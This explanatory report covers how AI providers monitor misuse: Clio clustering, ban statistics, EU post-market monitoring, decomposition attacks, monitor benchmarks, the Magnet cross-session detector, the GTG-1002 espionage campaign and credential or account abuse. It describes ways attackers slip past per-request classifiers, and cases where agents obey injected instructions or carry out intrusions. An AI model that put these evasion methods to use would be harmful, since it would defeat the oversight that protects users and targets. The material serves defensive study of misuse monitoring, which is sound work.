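2. Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups nearby summaries into clusters.
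3. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, since there may be thousands of them. An analyst can start with writing assistance and work down to help with a dark comedy.
5. The analyst explores the clusters on a map, which can show, for example, where Claude refused most often.

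Clio also discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or conversations. A final model reads the remaining descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

Clio reconstructed the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, in a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew. In another test, on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, 10 million would cost about $4,900, far less than paying people to read them.

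Anthropic removes some of the privacy protections when it uses Clio for enforcement. It keeps small clusters and skips the final privacy check. Authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts, because Anthropic has to identify an account before closing it. Customers can't assume that the privacy results for research also apply to safety investigations.

These investigations have found misuse that individual conversations didn't reveal. In one case, many accounts were used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded they were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic said it didn't punish anyone automatically based on a cluster alone.

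Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More usefully, the disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. But because the ratings also came from a model, Clio could not reveal mistakes that both the model and the classifiers made.

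Clio is much less useful for detecting rare misuse. The 100 harmful requests in the base-rate example might be about 100 different subjects and never form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent or show what people do with Claude's answers.

### Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only clusters and totals. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of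 the conversations, which was more than earlier research had suggested.

The studies also showed that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody may check Claude's answers against the original conversations. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and it may put conversations in the wrong categories if a question is badly worded. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but people use AI differently there, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a question was misphrased.

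The appendix gives other reasons for caution. Claude will find something wrong with every conversation if it is asked what went wrong and can't answer "nothing". The instructions for naming clusters also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, so it tends to exaggerate and can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data can produce different clusters, and Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. A provider that took the cluster names literally could conclude that misuse was widespread when most of the conversations were ordinary.

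Researchers dispute Anthropic's view of how well Clio protects privacy. Anthropic gave the published clusters to specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider who planted conversations could extract medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic considers the attack impractical on its real system because an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the conversations and few of them would end up in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might know the timing. The Imperial test doesn't resolve this disagreement because the specialists worked only from published results. The attack was tested on the version with all the privacy protections, so Anthropic's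 objections to it offer no reassurance about the enforcement version, which has fewer.

### What enforcement figures measure

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The figures below come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
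|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or blocked a large wave of automated sign-ups. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. They also combine serious crimes with lesser violations. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, and since January 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country may therefore be counted the same way as someone who uses it for fraud.

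Most importantly, Anthropic's published figures leave out everyone it didn't catch. If it banned 100 fraudsters, those could be nearly all of the fraudsters using its models or one in a thousand, and the published number would be the same. A provider that stopped looking for misuse could report no violations.

Appeals are weak evidence of wrongful bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them. But only about 3% of banned users appealed in the first half of 2026. Someone running thousands of automated accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent person may move to another provider instead. So we can't infer from the 42,000 overturned bans how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong.

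Child-safety reports show more directly how a new detection method changes the numbers. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for these reports, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614, and a classifier for images that weren't in the database of known material accounted for another 2,018. Without that classifier, the total would have been about 13% lower, even if users had uploaded the same images.

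OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. TechStory put OpenAI's total for the first half of 2025 at 75,027. OpenAI's child-safety report for that period says the company may send several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. We therefore can't use these numbers to count offenders or to judge whether OpenAI's users behave worse than Anthropic's.

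OpenAI publishes case studies, such as the one on the Chinese influence operations, but doesn't give a total for banned accounts alongside these figures. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered another case study, in which OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Unlike totals, case studies show what people were doing and how investigators recognised it. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and they too include only people it caught.

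### Legal duties to monitor use

US law requires technology companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material but not to search for it, so Anthropic went beyond the reporting duty when it decided to build a classifier for new images.

The European Union asks for more general monitoring. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

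Measure 3.5 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, concerns "post-market monitoring", or monitoring after release. Providers that sign the Code agree to gather information about:

- the model's capabilities;
- its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave;
- its affordances, such as the tools and systems it can use;
- its effects.

Providers use this information to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to update their model report to regulators. If they offer products built on their own model, they must monitor the model in those products too. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, searches of public forums and known malware, privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and records of violations of the provider's rules. The Code doesn't set a retention period or instruct providers to read individual conversations. According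 to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code also calls for providers to track and report serious incidents.

The Act will separately require providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a system for collecting and reviewing experience from use, according to the appliedAI Institute. This duty can fall on a company other than the model's host. For example, a firm that builds an exam-marking tool on a hosted model is the tool's provider under the Act, although the host may have better records of the requests.

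The Code also ties access to monitoring. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one of its example safety measures is to offer a model first to registered API users and open it more widely after successful monitoring. A provider that does this has to decide what counts as success. If it finds few violations, the first users may be following the rules, or its classifiers may be missing violations. It could find out more by having testers attempt violations and counting how many its systems detect.

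## Misuse that shows only across many requests

A request can be harmless on its own and still be part of a harmful project. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who apply for remote jobs under false identities. They ask a model for a cover letter and then for help with interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests, so neither one reveals the fraud.

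In a decomposition attack, someone splits a forbidden task into parts that look innocent. A classifier that evaluates one request at a time can easily miss the attack, however accurate it is, because the part it evaluates may actually be harmless.

### What a monitor has to join

To detect such a series, a monitor may have to join up to three things:

- Requests within a session. A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools). The earlier messages usually travel with each new one, so the provider can examine them together without keeping a separate record.
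- Sessions within an account. A new session normally starts without the contents of the last one, although the user remembers both. To join them, the provider needs an account identifier and some record of what happened before.
- Accounts that belong to the same person or group. Their identifiers differ, so the provider needs another link, such as a shared payment card, device or internet address.

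OpenAI said in a report quoted by Gizmodo that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. When a user sends one such request, the odds that this user is an attacker double from about 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which is still too low to justify closing the account.

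If the requests are independent, each further request of this kind doubles the odds again. In general, if a request is L times as likely to come from an attacker, the odds after n such requests are:

starting odds × Lⁿ

Twenty requests multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which brings them to about 10 to 1. If ten of a million users were attackers and all ten sent such a series, about one innocent user would have sent one too.

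The result depends on the provider knowing that the 20 requests belong together. If the attacker spreads them evenly over four accounts that the provider can't link, each account shows only five. Five doublings raise the starting odds of 1 in 100,000 to about 32 in 100,000, so each account looks almost certainly innocent. If the provider links the accounts, the odds return to about 10 to 1.

Real requests are not independent, and this usually weakens the inference. A student taking a network security course may ask 20 questions that attackers also ask, all because of the course, so the questions after the first few add little evidence. If her 20 questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the odds that she is an attacker are again 32 in 100,000. A provider that treated all 20 as independent would wrongly conclude that she was probably an attacker.

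Related requests can also reveal more together than they do separately. Many people want help with a login page or a bulk email, but far fewer need both in the name of a company they don't work for. A monitor therefore has to assess requests in combination, rather than just score each one and add up the scores.

### Monitors that read a whole conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors join requests within a single conversation. Their benchmark, from October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works for a user and calls tools such as email or web search:

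- In 582 transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests. Another 583 contain harmless tasks split in the same way.
- A further 582 mix harmless requests into a harmful series.
- In 1,644, the agent begins a harmful series and then refuses to go on.
- The other 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from outside, for example in an email that the agent reads. The agent obeys it in about two-thirds of them.

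The researchers compared 17 configurations of monitors. Fourteen were general language models with instructions to score how suspicious the conversation was, and three used models built for content moderation. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. These are the results for four monitors that ran on Google's Gemma 4 model:

| What the monitor does | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged in time window | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in time window |
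|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything and judges the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out quotations with one prompt and scores them with another | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor caught 78% of split tasks when it read single messages and up to 96% when it read the whole conversation. The single-message rate is surprisingly high. One reason may be that in many of these transcripts the agent does something plainly harmful well before the last request, so the parts aren't all as innocent as the definition of a decomposition attack requires.

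The monitor that judged the tasks together did little better than chance on prompt injection. Judging the agent's actions worked for both threats, because the agent has to act before either kind of harm occurs.

The time window in the table runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that completes the harmful goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the scores of the five monitors they checked rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early flag may be good enough if the provider only uses it to choose which accounts to investigate, but it is a serious fault if it automatically stops an innocent customer's work.

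On most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm happened.

The benchmark has several limits. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool. Language models also marked where harm began in the split tasks, and two of them chose the same message in only 27 of the 40 transcripts they both labelled. Pramod and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well monitors would work against someone trying to defeat them. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a monitor can connect separate sessions or accounts.

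A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a large service. If a monitor flags 96% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies the odds in the worked example by about ten. Three of the suspicious requests together raise the odds slightly less than that.

Rereading a conversation takes more computation as it grows. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 72 messages processes 2,628 messages in total, compared with 72 for a monitor that reads each message once. To follow a user for weeks, a provider needs a way to keep track of earlier messages with less computation.

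### Following a user from session to session

Isak and Dressman (2026) report in *Magnet* that users can get more help with a harmful task by spreading it over separate sessions. They ran 1,080 simulated attacks on nine models, covering phishing and incendiary devices. The attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 19% of attempts when they asked for everything at once, 26% when they spread the requests over one conversation, and 37% when they used separate sessions. Some models, including GPT-5.4, didn't show this pattern.

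Brown and colleagues had already tested two ways for a monitor to remember a user's earlier requests. The first was a rolling window of the most recent requests, always fewer than 100. It worked well when half of the requests were harmful, but when harmful requests were rare, harmless ones pushed them out of the window. The second method scored each request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they were. A language model then read these together and decided whether the user was harmful.

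The researchers tested the second method on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests. They measured how reliably a monitor ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 when it judged single requests and 0.86 when it judged users by their most suspicious requests. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both still produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

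This was a hard test because the harmless requests also came from a set of questions about hazardous subjects. In ordinary traffic, a provider would see many easier cases, such as requests for recipes and holiday plans, but it would also have far more innocent users to flag by mistake.

Isak and Dressman object that a monitor can't know in advance which requests are worth keeping, because an answer may become significant only when the same user obtains the missing pieces in later sessions. Their system, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead. Experts first list the components each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model examines the AI's answers, ignoring the user's stated purpose, and ticks any components the answers supplied. The ticks accumulate across sessions, and Magnet flags the user once enough of one attack's list is complete.

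Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases. A detector that judged each session alone found 45% of the attacks. One that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, much like Brown and colleagues' method, found 72%. Magnet, which uses a checklist, found 75%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct, although Magnet's figure has to be calculated from its combined score. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining a user's sessions, and using a checklist instead of selected messages made little difference.

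The checklist, Magnet, had a clearer advantage when a history contained many copies of the same session, because repeated answers add no new ticks. With 25 copies, Magnet found 66% of attacks and the 20-message detector found 43%. Extra harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors, contrary to a claim in Isak and Dressman's introduction. Brown and colleagues had found that harmless requests did cause problems, but Isak and Dressman's harmless material included ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which may have been easier to set aside.

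The 95% figure depends on a test set that was balanced between attacks and harmless cases. If exactly half were harmless, Magnet flagged about 4% of the harmless cases, so each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20. A flag therefore provides as much evidence as between four and five of the suspicious requests in the worked example. With one attacker per 100,000 users, only about one flag in 5,000 would be correct. A provider could use Magnet to choose which accounts to review, but not which to close.

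Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken into components. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker uses only one account, and they left linking accounts to later work.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign that the attackers divided up in this way. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

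The group's software divided the operation into technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and combined the results across sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. This kept the campaign hidden long enough for them to launch it.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". The company doesn't say which system flagged it or how long it had been running by then. Investigators spent the next ten days determining its full extent. They banned accounts as they identified them, informed affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

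The investigators estimated how much of the work Claude had done by itself from the pace and volume of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. The amount of data going into Claude also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for someone to read. Anthropic concluded that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

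As with the mathematics tutor's traffic, the pace and volume of requests alone can't show their purpose. A security firm running automated tests for a client might also make several requests a second.

Critics objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account. Security companies often publish technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file signatures, so that others can look for the same attackers. Anthropic's report contains none, and it doesn't set out the evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state.

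The estimate of 80% to 90% is also uncertain because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it could see only the group's use of Claude and had to infer how much work people did elsewhere. These objections affect the attribution and the estimate more than the claim that sustained activity revealed the campaign, although that claim also rests only on Anthropic's word. The campaign's speed may also have made it unusually easy to detect. A group that sent a few requests a day would have stood out much less.

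### How long a provider needs to keep records

A provider has to keep something from earlier sessions to connect them with later ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. The safety systems OpenAI already used for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately.

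The length of the window determines how slow a series the provider can detect. In the worked example, 17 independent requests are enough to make a user more likely than not to be an attacker. If the provider deletes each request at the end of the window, the chance that the user is an attacker, judging by the requests still on record, is:

| How often a suspicious request arrives | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
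|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Every 3 days | 0.004% | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Every 7 days | 0.002% | 0.02% | 4% |

These figures overstate what a provider could learn, because they are calculated as if requests were independent and the provider knew exactly how suspicious each one was. But they do show why no single window suits every kind of misuse. Thirty days is plenty of time to detect an attacker who sends a suspicious request every day, but far too short to detect one who sends one a week.

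A longer window helps with late reports from victims and lets the provider run a new classifier over older traffic. It can also help reveal stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that these are hard to detect unless the provider can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. The provider can recognise abnormal use more easily if it has a record of the account owner's normal use.

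But a longer record can make innocent people look suspicious. Magnet never removes a tick, so over a year the network-security student might collect every component on one of its lists. The provider would also hold more private text, which someone could steal or misuse.

A provider could track a series of requests by storing only Magnet's ticks, or the 30 most suspicious requests, and deleting the rest of this text. But a reviewer couldn't check whether a tick was correct without the conversation behind it, and the provider couldn't search deleted text for a kind of attack that nobody had listed yet. These limits are the best technical argument for keeping complete records for at least some time.

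Anthropic chose to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which its *Covered Models* describes as a minimum. It gives two main reasons. Some users make hundreds of slightly different attempts to get past a safeguard, and larger operations such as espionage or extortion become visible only when classifiers can examine many requests together. Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards adds that the company must store data for "a meaningful period of time" to connect activity across sessions and accounts. These reasons don't show that 30 days is the right period.

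These are good reasons to have a retention window, but they would support 14 or 60 days equally well. Hundreds of attempts at the same request might be obvious within hours, while an espionage campaign could last for months. Anthropic refers readers to a technical white paper for the threat model behind its policy. Thirty days is also OpenAI's default limit for abuse-monitoring logs, so convention may partly explain the choice.

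GTG-1002 provides a little more evidence. Claude kept track of the operation across sessions that spanned several days, so records kept for only a day or two probably wouldn't have been enough to reconstruct it. The length of the investigation, ten days, matters less because Anthropic can keep data longer once it is part of a safety investigation, though records from accounts not yet connected to the case would still expire. Anthropic hasn't said how long the campaign ran before the company noticed it, which would be the most useful figure.

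The three evaluations don't settle the question either, because they measured histories in messages, requests or sessions, and none compared retention windows of different lengths in days. A provider could compare windows by checking how many of its closed cases its monitors would have found with 7, 14 or 30 days of records. But it couldn't test a window that requires records it has already deleted, and its closed cases would leave out any campaign too slow for it to have noticed.

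## Who is behind an account

In Isak and Dressman's tests, each attacker had one account, so a monitor could treat each account as one person. Real providers can't assume that an account is one person. It is only an entry in the provider's records with credentials attached. A customer holds the account, an end user sends the requests, and another organisation may benefit from the answers.

The customer, the end user and the beneficiary can all be different, even in an ordinary case. If a bank hires a security firm to test its website, the firm is the customer, one of the firm's engineers is the end user, and the bank is the beneficiary. The provider may never learn that the bank is involved.

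Some of these distinctions appear in contracts. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let a customer build its models into an application and offer that application to end users. A version of OpenAI's customer terms in a US government purchasing file forbids customers to "buy, sell, or transfer API keys". So the firm with the mathematics tutor may sell access to the tutor but not to its API key. OpenAI may find it hard to tell which the firm is doing, because in both cases requests from many strangers arrive under one key.

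### From the end user to the provider

A request can go straight from an application to the provider, or it can pass through other companies first. Some application builders use a gateway, which offers many providers' models through one API. Others reach the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.

| Link in the chain | What it can usually see | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Their own identity and purpose | The prompt |
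| Application builder | The user's log-in, any payment and the whole conversation | The prompt and a key, plus an identifier for the user if the builder chooses |
| Gateway | The builder's account, the prompt and any identifier the builder sends | The prompt, with an identity for the user or for the builder's whole account |
| Cloud platform | The cloud customer and the credentials in use | Depends on the platform, the model and the customer's settings |

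The provider, at the far end of this chain, often knows the least about the person who typed the prompt. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may know less about who is asking, and why, when requests come through another company's platform.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also applies when its most capable models run on other companies' clouds, but reviewing the data there takes extra arrangements. *Cyber Verification Program* describes Anthropic's scheme for vetted security professionals, which customers can use on Google's Agent Platform only if they switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. An October 2026 version of the document explains that Amazon Bedrock did not yet support the human review of automated flags that the scheme requires by default. Anthropic therefore admitted only those Bedrock customers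 it had already exempted from data retention. This oddly excluded Bedrock customers who had agreed to retention.

### Identifiers for end users

Builders can tell the provider which requests come from the same person without naming that person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks them to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, made by hashing the user's name or email address. Hashing the same input always produces the same code, which is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that one pupil sent 20 questions without learning who she is. If the pupil has not logged in, the builder can send a code for the session instead, but she will look like a new user in her next session.

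Suppose the mathematics tutor has 10,000 pupils, and one in 500 asks something suspicious in a given month. The firm's key will show 20 suspicious requests. In the earlier example, 20 such requests from one user meant that the user was very probably an attacker. Here they come from 20 pupils who asked one strange question each, and without identifiers the provider can't tell the two cases apart.

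OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. Builders have an incentive to use them because identifiers limit the damage one user can do. According to OpenAI's developer guide, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. At present it may do so for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It can't currently unblock an identifier, even if the block was a mistake, and it relies on the builder to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

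Gateways such as OpenRouter add another layer. OpenRouter combines the identifier a builder supplies for each user with its own hashed identity and sends the result to the model provider. If the builder supplies no identifier, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the builder's whole account.

All of this depends on the builder being honest. A dishonest builder can invent a new identifier for every request, which makes one attacker look like thousands of harmless users.

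### What each identity check proves

Take the engineer who wanted help testing her company's login page. To get fewer refusals, she may have to pass a series of checks.

**Log-in and payment.** Confirming an email address shows that the user controls a mailbox. A card payment shows that a bank accepted the charge, but the card may be stolen or belong to the user's employer. OpenAI still advises developers that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk. Cards can also help link accounts to the same person, because someone who opens 50 accounts may not have 50 cards.

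**Identity documents.** Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may also ask for a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI's process includes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. If the engineer passes, the provider knows that someone who resembles the photograph presented a document that appeared genuine. It doesn't know her occupation, her employer or who will use the account next week.

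**Organisation verification.** Anthropic also asks a company for its legal name, address and registration number. An owner or administrator of the company's account must apply. These checks show that the company exists and that the applicant has authority over the account. The company could still be acting for others, and someone could register a firm only to get them access.

A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier with an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Such evidence is harder to fake than a job title, but it shows only what the firm has done in the past.

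The term "know your customer" comes from banking, where the law obliges banks to identify their customers and, for companies, the people who own or control them. After an account opens, banks keep checking. They establish what is normal for a customer so that abnormal activity stands out, and they look harder at high-risk customers. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with this practice. The comparison helps explain why checking documents is only the start of knowing a customer. It is less useful for identifying who benefits, because even a company's owner may not be the one who gains from a particular answer from the model.

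None of these checks ensures that the person who passed them is the one using the account later, so providers also control how users sign in. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register a physical security key holding a credential that nobody can copy to another device. The engineer could still lend her key to a colleague, but a remote thief who had her password couldn't sign in without the key.

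Software that calls an API can't touch a physical security key, so Anthropic makes programme members replace their API keys at least every seven days. This means a stolen key works for a week at most. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys in favour of temporary credentials issued through the customer's own systems.

### Stolen credentials and Storm-2139

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported that in late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate illicit content. Microsoft investigated and concluded that the keys had been stolen.

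Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the scheme to a network it calls Storm-2139. Some members built tools for abusing AI services, and others adapted them and supplied them to paying users. The users made images, often sexual ones of celebrities who had not consented. The network had found customers' exposed credentials in public sources.

An identity check on the account holders would not have prevented this, because they were genuine customers. The keys identified them correctly, but other people were sending the requests, and Microsoft could not easily find those people. It sued ten unidentified defendants in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* then named four defendants and listed the rest as "Does 4-10". Microsoft announced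 the names in February 2025, seven months after it noticed the misuse, and placed the four in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are still one party's allegations, and an early court order doesn't prove them. But Microsoft had good reason to be accurate about whose keys were involved, since admitting that its customers' accounts were open to abuse made it look bad. The number of people using the keys is much less certain. One emailed tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some of those writing to its lawyers belonged to the network and were trying to shift the blame.

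### Resale and 24,000 false accounts

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's outputs and train their own models on them. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It counted more than 16 million exchanges:

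| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

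That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The individual requests were unremarkable too. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, so the pattern was visible only after Anthropic linked the accounts.

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. In such a case, the account is in a false name, the reseller controls it, and it benefits a company that Anthropic would have turned away. When Anthropic closed an account, the service replaced it.

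Stricter identity checks would make each replacement account more expensive. Hypothetically, if a false account costs $10, then 24,000 of them cost $240,000, or about 1.5 cents per exchange. At $100 per account, the cost would be about 15 cents per exchange. A developer might well still pay that, and its share would be smaller if the resellers spread their costs over other customers. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says the resellers exploited most.

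TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or to requests for comment by publication. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies and supports US export controls, which it argues these campaigns undermine. A February report by Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. That dispute is about what the companies may do with the outputs. If Anthropic is right about the false accounts, the companies broke its terms whatever their purpose.

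### Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to secure critical software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of outsiders also gained access through a contractor's environment on the day of the announcement.

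Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said in April that one member of the group worked for a third-party contractor of Anthropic's. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

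In its statement, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said where the access had reportedly occurred. The other details come from press reports, and the statement doesn't say whether Anthropic had noticed the access before a journalist asked about it. If the reports are right, the weak point was a company that Anthropic had chosen to trust. Anthropic would have learned little from vetting that company about who could reach the model through the company's systems.

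### What trusted-access programmes offer and require

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now Daybreak. Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, incident response |
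| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

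Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for its highest tier. Some uses, such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, are prohibited in every tier.

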